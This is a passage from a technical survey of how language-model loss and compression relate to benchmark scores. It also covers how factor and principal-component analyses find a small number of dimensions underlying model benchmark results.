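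The law also applies to pairs of models trained on different data, if both have the same number of parameters and training tokens. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured each model's loss on the kind of text it was trained on and found κ between 0.88 and 1.13 for such pairs. The curves were therefore nearly straight, but they warn that fitting straight lines would make the extrapolations substantially worse.

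Curves comparing a single model's losses on two kinds of text bent more. As models trained on web text with little code improved on that text, their loss on code fell quickly at first and then slowly. Loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, by contrast, usually fell more with later improvements in training loss (κ below 1). Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions resemble rare kinds of training text, which models learn only when they are large or late in training.

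If the law holds exactly, the best model size for a given amount of compute is the same for every collection of text. L_y rises whenever L_x does, so the same combination of parameters and tokens minimizes both. This was roughly true of the six collections, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues call it a strong conclusion and expect it may fail for other collections.

A developer with a scaling law fitted to 88 models trained on one collection could translate it into a law for new text with fewer training runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used only eight models trained on the new text to fit the relation between the two losses, then used that relation to translate the old law. The translated laws explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variation in loss among all 88 models on the new text, almost as much as laws fitted directly to all 88. Laws fitted only to the eight new models explained 45% to 97.5%.

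They also predicted a large model's loss on benchmark answers after training on new text, assuming that the team had already trained a model of the same size on educational web pages. The table gives the average relative error in the predicted loss over the five other collections.

| Answers to | From the old model's training loss | From the old model's loss on the same answers | From compute alone | Assuming no change |
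|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and math | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

The old model's training loss gave slightly better predictions than compute on three of the four tasks. Its loss on the same answers was a less reliable predictor, probably because both losses in the comparison then contain noise from a small benchmark. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that the failures come mostly from bad estimates of the irreducible losses, which Lourie and colleagues also found hard to estimate from small models.

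### Which parts of the recipe change the curve

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe, so they could not tell which parts of the recipe determine the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted a base model's checkpoints, with loss on one text on the first axis and loss on another text or on test answers on the second. Then they changed one setting, trained the model again and plotted the new checkpoints. The new points lie elsewhere on the same curve if the change only makes training faster or slower, but form a new curve if it changes what a model gains from a given improvement in loss.

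The researchers trained Llama models with about 417 million parameters and Mamba models with about 420 million. They used one of three datasets for each run: FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages; C4; or the Pile without its copyrighted parts, which combines web pages with sources such as papers and code. They also varied the number and width of the layers, the context length (from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens), the learning rate, and the learning-rate schedule, of which they tried two. They added public models from other developers. A typical configuration supplied 200 to 800 checkpoints.

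Only changing the training data consistently moved the points to a clearly different curve. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile changed the curve slightly. In contrast, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a single curve for fresh, repeated and paraphrased text, but they drew all the text from the same source and compared averages over several tasks.

Three of their Llama models show how much training data can affect loss. All three have 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. None of them trained on RefinedWeb, a general collection of web pages.

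| Training text | Loss on RefinedWeb | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on PIQA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.74 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| The Pile | 3.77 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| C4 | 3.82 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |

The losses on web text differ by at most 0.08 nats, but those on MMLU answers differ by more than 3. The model trained on educational pages does best on MMLU's exam questions. The model trained on C4 has the highest loss on RefinedWeb, yet it does best on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. No single loss on general text could rank the models correctly on all three tests.

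These losses cover only the correct answers. A model trained on educational pages may assign a higher probability to all the options in an exam question, including the wrong ones, so we can't tell from the table how many more questions it would answer correctly.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed their conclusion about tokenizers between versions of their paper. In an earlier version, they wrote that the training data and the tokenizer determine the curve. In the abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference ICML, they instead list the tokenizer among the factors that generally have limited impact. In the full text of that version, they compare tokenizers using losses in bits per byte and call their effect minor, although one sentence about architecture still groups the tokenizer with the training data as something that matters.

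Part of the change may come from measuring loss per token, since a new tokenizer can then shift the curve even if the model predicts the text equally well. The published comparison covers only a few tokenizers, with vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens, so a tokenizer that splits text very differently could have a larger effect.

One group of public models also lay clearly off the curve for their training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them. Their own models used separate tables. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, architecture matters more than their other comparisons suggest.

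Training data also matters most when models are compared by accuracy. Lourie and colleagues found that which of two training datasets was better could depend on the text used to measure validation loss. Models that Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4 stayed at chance on code and math.

### Compression and scores across model families

Huang and colleagues found that losses can be quite informative for comparing models from different developers, despite the large effect of training data. They tested 31 public base models: 19 general-purpose models from nine series, nine code models and three math models. The models differed in tokenizer, training data and size, and a few had unusual architectures.

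Huang and colleagues collected recent documents to reduce the chance that the models had trained on the test text. They matched web pages with benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, Python code with programming benchmarks, and mathematics papers with math benchmarks, collecting about 100 million characters of each kind of text. For each area, they fitted a straight line relating models' average benchmark scores to their bits per character on the matching text.

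| Text | Benchmarks | Models in the fit | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Knowledge and common sense | 19 | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Python code | Programming | 28 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics papers | Math | 19 | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

Averaging over all three areas gave a correlation of −0.93 and a typical error of 3.1 points. Scores on most individual benchmarks also had correlations of about −0.9 with loss on the matching text. About 3 million characters were enough for the correlation on knowledge tasks to stabilize, so measuring compression requires much less text than Huang and colleagues collected.

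The fit was much weaker when the text did not match the benchmarks, as with math scores and compression of web pages, or knowledge scores and compression of code. Smaller mismatches also weakened the fit. The correlation for MMLU was −0.890 with web pages and −0.930 with textbooks. When models solved GSM8K problems by writing short programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers tracked their scores better than compression of either alone.

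The choice of text matters a lot because average loss on web pages, which contain very few proofs, can hide large differences in math ability. Predicting math scores therefore requires measuring loss on mathematical text. Huang and colleagues matched texts to benchmarks by broad subject and left open how to find the best text for a given benchmark.

Even when compression and benchmark scores correlate strongly across many models, models that compress text about equally well can have quite different scores. On the web pages, Mistral-7B, Llama-1-13B and Llama-2-7B had 0.605, 0.609 and 0.612 bits per character, but their average knowledge scores were 57.1, 54.2 and 51.1. On Python code, CodeLlama-13B compressed slightly better than DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, at 0.251 bits per character against 0.262, but scored lower on programming, at 37.1 against 46.6. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek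 models were trained on private data similar to the benchmarks, but could not check this.

They left three Qwen models out of the math fit because the models seemed to have trained on benchmark questions. They checked for this by looking at the least likely 20% of the tokens in each question. An unseen question usually contains a few surprising tokens, so if a model gives even these tokens high probabilities, it has probably seen the question before. The Qwen models gave unusually high probabilities to the training questions of two math benchmarks and to the test questions of one. Including their published scores weakens the correlation from −0.95 to about −0.89. The reason for excluding these models doesn't depend on how well they fit the line, but it does show that compression can't predict scores that come from training on benchmark questions.

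The results also depend on which models are compared. Huang and colleagues' general-purpose models had between 6 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones tended to be better at both compressing text and answering questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models of similar size, each trained on a single collection, so differences in the data were much more visible. Patel and colleagues compared 18 post-trained reasoning models and found that loss on web pages had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with scores on hard benchmarks. Huang and colleagues excluded post-trained models because post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text. They also warn that their result may not apply to models too weak to do the tasks.

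### Is the relation a straight line?

Xuyang and colleagues repeated the programming comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation between compression and the average score on the same Python benchmarks. They thought the scores might be unreliable, because some models write correct code in a form that the grader cannot extract, and others may have seen instructions similar to the benchmark during pretraining, which would raise their scores.

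They therefore briefly trained each model further on 4,995 examples of code in the format the benchmarks required, stopping once nearly all its answers could be extracted. Before this training, StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on one Python benchmark, and afterwards it gave one. They also tested more kinds of tasks, including repairing and explaining code, in several programming languages. To measure compression, they collected 17 million characters of code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024.

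Bits per character now had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the average score. In such a relation, every reduction of a given size in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. If one reduction raises a score from 10% to 20%, another of the same size raises it to 40%. A short stretch of this curve looks nearly straight, and Xuyang and colleagues think Huang and colleagues saw such a stretch.

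They report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line. One fit predicts the logarithm of the score and the other predicts the score itself, so these errors may be in different units, and we can't conclude from them that the logarithmic fit is twice as good. Like Huang and colleagues' line, the logarithmic curve would eventually pass 100%, so it can describe only a limited range of models.

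The fits for individual kinds of programming task were clearly worse than the fit for the average score. Python scores followed compression of Python code well, but scores on SQL, a database query language, followed compression of SQL code poorly. Xuyang and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained much more Python than SQL, which left the models with uneven SQL skills. On one benchmark covering many languages, some Qwen models scored below 10% because they kept producing repetitive or meaningless text after their answers, a failure that can't be detected by measuring compression of well-written code.

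### Choosing training text from other models' losses

If the relation between loss and scores depends on the text, it can also show which text is useful for training. Thrush and colleagues used this idea to select data without training any models for the purpose. They measured the bits per byte of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 websites, then compared these losses with the models' benchmark scores.

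For each website, they checked every pair of models to see whether the one with the better benchmark score also had the lower loss on that site. They weighted each pair by the difference between the two models' ranks by loss. Using ranks instead of raw losses keeps a few models with extreme losses from dominating the result. A website gets a high value if models that predict its pages well also tend to do well on the benchmark.

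Such a correlation alone does not show that training on the website would help. Thrush and colleagues give a mathematical reason why it might. They assume that a model's benchmark error is

error = f(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + noise)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are its losses on different websites, the θs are fixed weights, and f is a function that always increases. If no weight is negative, a developer can sample training text from each website in proportion to its weight. The pretraining loss is then the same weighted average that determines the error, apart from scale and noise, so lowering the loss should improve the score. In practice, they took all the text from the website with the highest value, then from the next, until they had enough, and trained a simple classifier to recognize similar pages.

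They tested the selected text by training models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens and comparing the results with those of six other selection methods on eight benchmarks. Their method had an average rank of 1.75, where 1 is best, compared with 3.75 for training on unselected text. A hand-designed classifier combined with a manual choice of language had the best average rank, 1.375. The language choice helped a lot because four of the eight benchmarks were translations of the same test into other languages.

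Thrush and colleagues then published their plans for further experiments before running them. With models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their method beat the hand-designed classifier on average across 22 benchmarks when both were used to select from raw web text, and its advantage grew with model size. The method didn't help when the text had already been heavily filtered. In that text, all the websites had correlations between 0.23 and 0.33, so there was little reason to prefer one over another.

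They also used the losses to predict how models left out of the fit would rank on the benchmarks. The predictions were good for models with unusual architectures, including Mamba, and for those with very small or large vocabularies, but worse for many models trained on unusual data, such as code, several languages or text written by GPT-4. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a similar pattern by changing one part of the training setup at a time.

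### Choosing between collections with small models

A developer can compare collections of text directly by training a small model on each and keeping the collection that gives the best scores. This works only if the collections rank in the same order for large models. To check this, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Every full run had 100 training tokens per parameter. Lourie and colleagues later used the same models in their reanalysis.

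Models with 150 million parameters can help predict which of two collections of training data will give the better average score at 1 billion parameters. Ranking 25 collections by the smaller models' scores gave the right answer for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each smaller run takes only about 2% of the compute of a run with 1 billion parameters, because it also trains on fewer tokens. The ranking was still wrong for about 60 of the 300 pairs.

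Eight versions of a forecast from several model sizes did no better than ranking the collections at one size with the same compute. Most were two-stage forecasts, and one was direct. In principle, a forecast can detect that one collection will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot. Magnusson and colleagues did see many trends cross, though random variation may have caused some of the crossings. Errors in fitting curves to each collection apparently at least cancelled out any advantage from predicting the crossings.

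Small forecast errors can still lead to the wrong choice. If two collections would produce scores of 50% and 51%, but the forecasts are 51% and 50%, each forecast is off by only one point and the developer picks the worse collection. At 1 billion parameters, changing only the random seed made scores vary with a standard deviation of up to about 2 points on most tasks. Magnusson and colleagues averaged three seeds to decide which collection was better, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

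The compute needed also depended on the benchmark. Small models predicted the order of the collections on ARC-Easy with about a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute, while HellaSwag needed far more. On BoolQ, the only models that predicted the order better than chance were full-size models partway through training. On the easiest benchmarks to predict, scores varied little between seeds or differed widely between collections.

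Predictions from small models often improved when Magnusson and colleagues replaced accuracy with the average probability of the correct answer. With this measure, they correctly ordered more than 80% of the pairs of data collections on five benchmarks or groups of benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, using 0.01% of the large models' compute. The total probability of all the answer options worked about as well on many tasks. This total may show that a collection contains text on the right subject, even before the model can tell the correct answer from the others. As the small models approached the size of the large ones, accuracy became the better predictor.

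On the two programming benchmarks, the change of measure raised the share of correct choices from about chance to 80%. On two math benchmarks, it made almost no difference to predictions of accuracy. Results from small models predicted which text would lead large models to assign a higher probability to the reference solutions, but not which text would lead them to solve more problems.

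## How many dimensions account for benchmark scores?

Developers of closed models rarely publish losses, but they publish benchmark scores. We can put these scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then ask how many numbers per model we need to reproduce the table. With 100 benchmarks, the answer could be anything from 1 to 100.

### When one number per model is enough

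Suppose that four models take three tests.

| Model | Science | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 40 |

If the models get the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the tests get the weights 20, 15 and 10, every score is a model's number times a test's weight, so 7 numbers reproduce all 12 scores. A table like this has rank 1. In a table of rank 2, every model has two numbers, every test has two weights, and each score is the sum of two such products. A table is low-rank if its rank is much smaller than both its number of rows and its number of columns.

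Low rank makes it possible to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its score on another. For example, scores have rank one if each model has a single number that is multiplied by 20 to give its science score, 15 for math and 10 for coding. A model that scores 50 in science must then have the number 2.5, so it should score 37.5 in math and 25 in coding.

If we add model E, which scores 40 in science, 30 in math and 40 in coding, one number per model is no longer enough. Its science and math scores give it the number 2, which predicts only 20 in coding. We can account for the missing 20 points with a second number for each model, which is 1 for model E and 0 for the others, and a second weight for each test, which is 20 for coding and 0 for the others. The table now has rank 2 because it takes two numbers per model to reproduce it.

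Real scores contain random errors, so no small set of numbers reproduces them exactly. We can instead ask how much error remains with one number per model, with two, and so on. Because scores also have a floor and a ceiling, many researchers first apply the logit, log(s/(100 − s)), to each percentage score s. The logit is the inverse of the logistic function and spreads out scores near 0% and 100%.

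### Principal components, factors and missing scores

Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average score on each test, which leaves only the differences between models. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of this variation as possible. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Researchers usually report each component's share of the total variance.

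In the table with model E, the first component accounts for 93% of the variance. But if we used only that component, we would estimate model E's coding score as 26, when it was actually 40. So a component can account for most of the variance and still leave a large error for one unusual model. The share also depends on how we scale the tests. If we first give all three tests the same variance, the share falls to 89%, because coding, which had the smallest spread, now counts as much as the others.

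Factor analysis separates what tests have in common from what is specific to each one. With one factor and standardized scores, the model is

z = λf + e

where z is a model's score on a test, f is the model's value on the factor, λ is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on the factor), and e is everything specific to that test, including measurement error. The squared loading is the share of the test's variance that comes from the factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that forecasting methods built on principal components overfit the benchmarks they start from because they ignore this error.

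Factor analysis and principal component analysis can attribute different percentages of variance to the first dimension of the same table of scores. Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. A single factor with loadings of 0.71 fully explains these correlations and accounts for half of the variance. The first principal component accounts for two thirds, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

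Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components or factors to keep. They generate random tables of the same shape as the score table and keep only the components that are larger than those in the random tables.

Both methods normally need a complete table, but most public tables are missing many scores, which matrix completion can estimate. One common procedure, Soft-Impute, starts with a guess for each missing score and finds the closest table of a chosen rank. It then replaces only the guesses with values from that table, and repeats the process until the values stop changing. Researchers test the procedure by hiding some known scores and checking how well it recovers them.

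### Early factor analyses

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks. They found three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, core language modeling and reasoning. The factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, about 82% in total. They concluded that language models have several distinct abilities rather than a single general one.

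The data covered only 29 models, and 17 of them came from two developers, OpenAI and Cohere. One index of how well the factors reproduced the correlations was 0.70, while researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the small sample. As a check, they used a second, Bayesian method, which grouped most of the tasks in the same way.

The three factors could also coexist with a strong general one. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. At that correlation, a plain average of the 27 standardized scores captures about 58% of their variance, so the first principal component must capture at least that much. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, re-expressing them so that each task depends mainly on one. Rotation spreads the variance over the factors without changing how well they fit.

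Three of the four tasks most closely tied to their language-modeling factor measure bits per byte, a form of loss, on ordinary text. The factor correlated at 0.43 with comprehension and only 0.22 with reasoning. But the sample mixed base and post-trained models, and those trained to follow instructions tended to do worse on the language-modeling factor and better on the reasoning one, so the weak correlation with reasoning doesn't show that loss is a poor guide to reasoning in base models.

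By contrast, Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance in the scores of 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. A second factor raised this only to 87%. Ilić included only tests on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, just above chance. This left just over 20 tests, all but three of them MMLU subjects, with an average correlation of 0.84 between tests. One factor also accounted for 85% of the variance in the scores of 88 models on an older set of language tests.

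The later *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used 591 models and 12 tests, with more math tests than the earlier study. The average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Some later papers confuse the two results. For example, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) attributes the earlier study's figure of 85% to the study of 591 models.

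Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor above four narrower ones for reasoning, knowledge, reading and math, as in a standard theory of human intelligence. That model gave impossible negative variances, and a model with a single factor fitted poorly. The model that worked had a general factor, a weaker one for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. A general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in human test scores, so the one for language models is stronger. Part of the reason may be that some of the model tests had thousands of questions, which makes scores less noisy and correlations higher. Among the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation was 0.63.

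Three analyses from 2026 used other tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* covers widely used benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* covers cybersecurity tasks. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues gave open models text versions of psychological experiments on memory, attention, social reasoning and confidence.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Dimensions | Share of variance |
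|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27, varied | 3 | 82% together |
| Ilić | 1,232 | Just over 20, mostly MMLU | 1 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, knowledge, reading, reasoning and math | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% for the general one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10, widely used | 1 | 75% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23, cybersecurity | 1 | 95% |
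| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13, psychological | 2 | Not comparable |

The highest share comes from the narrowest subject and the fewest models, and the next highest from tests that are nearly all multiple-choice exams. Tests that resemble each other will produce one strong dimension for almost any set of models, so these percentages depend as much on the choice of tests as on the models.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether psychologists' categories help to predict scores. For each task, they predicted the scores of held-out model families, first from a general component alone and then from that component plus the average score on the other tasks in the same category. Random groups of the same sizes worked about as well as the psychologists' categories. The second dimension in their data is therefore not simply a difference between categories such as memory and social reasoning.

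### Predicting 133 benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos wanted to know whether developers could skip most of their tests. They collected published scores from announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. The resulting table, from May 2026, has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but its 2,604 scores fill only 23% of the cells. The benchmarks include competition math, coding, long documents, images and tool use.

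The scores come from many sources, which used different prompts and amounts of computation per answer. A predictor trained on this table therefore estimates the score someone would probably publish, which can differ from the result of a controlled test.

To find the rank of the score table, they hid some of the scores and used Soft-Impute to recover them at different ranks. The error was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks, for both raw and logit-transformed scores. To test whether the method was relying on closely related models, such as an earlier version of the same model, they removed the newest 17 models from the table and predicted each one separately from older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best for logit-transformed scores, while ranks 1, 2 and 3 did about equally well for raw scores.

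They then compared 84 combinations of scaling and prediction method. The one they chose, BenchPress, takes the logit of every percentage score, standardizes each benchmark, and predicts

x̂ = x̄ + (x̄_m − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Here x̄ is the average of all known scores, x̄_m is the model's average and x̄_b is the benchmark's average. The numbers u₁ and u₂ are specific to the model, and v₁ and v₂ are specific to the benchmark. The first three terms predict that a strong model will be strong on every benchmark, and the last two correct for what the model is unusually good or bad at.

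The method predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when using each benchmark's average as the prediction. It ranked two models correctly on a benchmark 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their true scores differed by at least 5 points.

GPT-5.5 did about as well, with a median error of 4.7 points, when Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave it the scores of five similar models and hid all the names. With the names visible, its median error fell to 3.5 points. The names may have let it recall some published scores or use other information about particular models that isn't in a table of scores.

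### Five benchmarks instead of 133

If two or three numbers describe a model, a few well-chosen benchmarks should be enough to find them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos added benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the error in predicting the rest of the table. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces rating for competitive programming, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). With these five, the median error was 3.93 points. With a cheaper set of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, two math benchmarks and a coding benchmark, it was 4.55.

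Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they warn against treating the result as an estimate for new data. They also counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error, but this lowers the median only moderately because five benchmarks can supply at most 420 of the 2,604 scores, or 16%.

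The same counting rule matters more in their test on new releases. They predicted the scores of 27 models using only older models and 1, 5 or 10 revealed scores from the new model. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Each revealed score counts as an error of zero, so for a model with 25 scores, 10 of them revealed, the median is the third smallest of the 15 real errors. The drop to 2.6 points is therefore partly an effect of how they counted. The figure for five revealed scores is more informative, because the median for the same model would be the eighth smallest of 20 real errors.

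BenchPress also worked on tables that other people had collected. On one from HELM, with 83 models and 207 benchmarks, its median error was 2.9 points, but predicting each benchmark's median gave an error of only 4.1. On a much larger collection, with 653 models and 498 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was again 2.9, compared with 7.0 for predicting the median. On an August 2026 update of BenchPress's own table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its error was 4.4.

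### How strong is the evidence for two dimensions?

The number of dimensions that gives the lowest error on hidden scores is the number the data can support, and the models may differ along more. On average, the table has 31 scores per model and 20 per benchmark, and some benchmarks have only 8. Each extra dimension adds a weight for every benchmark, which is hard to estimate from so few scores, so a third dimension could make predictions worse even if it is real. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe rank 2 as a property of the current table and say that a third factor may emerge as it grows.

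BenchPress uses three numbers per model: the model's average, u₁ and u₂. Soft-Impute, which uses only two, had a median error of 5.1 points with the logit transform, against 4.6 for BenchPress. The methods also differ in other ways, so the extra number may not explain the whole improvement. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 from the Soft-Impute test and kept it for the correction in BenchPress, without checking whether one or three products would work better once each model has its own average.

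Their other main evidence comes from the parts of the table with no gaps, where they could calculate components directly.

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90% | 98% |
| 7 | 11 | 78% | 91% |
| 10 | 7 | 87% | 95% |
| 13 | 6 | 90% | 96% |

These tables are too small to reveal many dimensions. Once we subtract each benchmark's average, six models can differ along at most five dimensions, however many abilities they have. Two components would account for well over half of the variance in a table of that size even if the scores were random. They actually account for 96%, so the scores do have structure. But we can't tell from 4 or 13 benchmarks how many dimensions 133 benchmarks need. In three of the four tables, the first component alone accounts for nearly 90% of the variance.

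Correlations between pairs of benchmarks look stronger than they are. For 127 of 132 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found another benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.85 in absolute value, but some pairs had only five models in common. Two unrelated benchmarks with five shared models would reach 0.85 about 7% of the time by chance, so a benchmark compared with dozens of others on five models each would almost certainly reach it with at least one. The researchers report a correlation of 0.99 between a benchmark of professional work and one of web search across five leading models, and they attribute it to which models were in the sample.

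Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category did not make predictions significantly worse, which is a better sign of general structure. The method can apparently predict a math score without other math scores, as long as it has enough scores from other categories.

### A single scale for models and benchmarks

Some researchers do without a second dimension on purpose. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models from different years that had never taken the same tests. They assume that

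score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1.

For example, GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77, and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

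The curve also needs only one number per model to describe how scores on an easy benchmark level off just as scores on a hard one start to rise. A straight-line method may need extra components to describe this.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The estimated capabilities also tracked a measure not used in the fit, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long people need for them. The capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks.

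The remaining variation is partly noise, but some of it follows a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model, and that they chose to use one for simplicity.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and it covers only models with at least four benchmark scores. Separate indices cover math, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a math index of 160 does as well at math as expected of a model with a general index of 160. The general index alone would not show this strength in math. Highly specialized models can also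 get a low general index despite being very good in their own field.

### Why the range of models matters

Benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common, and the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

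Much of this agreement could come from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 will lose to a model from 2025 on practically any test. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of overall progress, which both benchmarks share, and strengths specific to that benchmark. If progress has a standard deviation of 20 points among models from many years, and the specific strengths have a standard deviation of 8, the correlation between the two scores is 20²/(20² + 8²), or 0.86. Among models from a single year, the standard deviation of progress might be only 6 points. The correlation then falls to 6²/(6² + 8²), or 0.36, even though the specific strengths vary as much as before. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, and notes that many of the correlations are based on few models.

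A table of benchmark scores that spans many years of models will look closer to one-dimensional than a table of current models. Two new models may have nearly the same overall level, in which case the remaining differences determine which is better for a given task.

### The second component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. Burnham kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score with a weighted average of the five nearest neighbors in the table. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar.

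The second component had positive weights on benchmarks where a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer, working in a simulated company or building a factory in a video game. It had negative weights on tests of video and visual physics and on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a math benchmark. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham therefore named it "Claudiness", meaning that a model is good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and math.

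In parallel analysis, this component was only about as large as expected in random data, so its statistical significance was borderline. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have made those models look more alike than they are. However, the component fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, and Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their single-scale model. Their finding is only partly independent support, because both analyses used essentially the same data.

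In the first component of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign. In the second, four of the five models at one end are again versions of Claude, and competition math is again at the opposite end. But among the agentic tasks, web search and a cybersecurity task are now on the side of math, while coding and long documents are on the side of Claude. These Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, and the benchmarks at the opposite end include two math contests from 2026, so the component may partly separate older results from newer ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated the component after filling in the table's empty cells, which were 77% of the total.

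Ruan and colleagues found a different second component, with math and coding on the same side. All three analyses have a first component along which models improve at nearly everything, but their second components differ. A second number estimated from one set of benchmarks may therefore not measure the same thing as one estimated from another set.

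## How do observational scaling laws predict across model families?

Ruan and colleagues used public models from many developers to test whether the few numbers that summarize a model's benchmark scores can also predict its scores on new tasks. Compute alone is a poor predictor for such a mixed group, as four models from their data show.

| Model | Training compute | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
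|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 7.1 × 10^22 | 27% | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-2B | 7.2 × 10^22 | 42% | 72% | 23% |
| Llama-13B | 7.8 × 10^22 | 48% | 81% | 16% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 5.9 × 10^22 | 39% | 48% | 32% |

All four models took similar amounts of compute, but on MMLU OPT-66B scores close to chance and Llama-13B scores 48%. A single curve from compute to MMLU accuracy would predict nearly the same score for all four. The models' ranking also depends on the test. StarCoder2-3B, a model for writing code, has the best score on HumanEval and by far the worst on HellaSwag.

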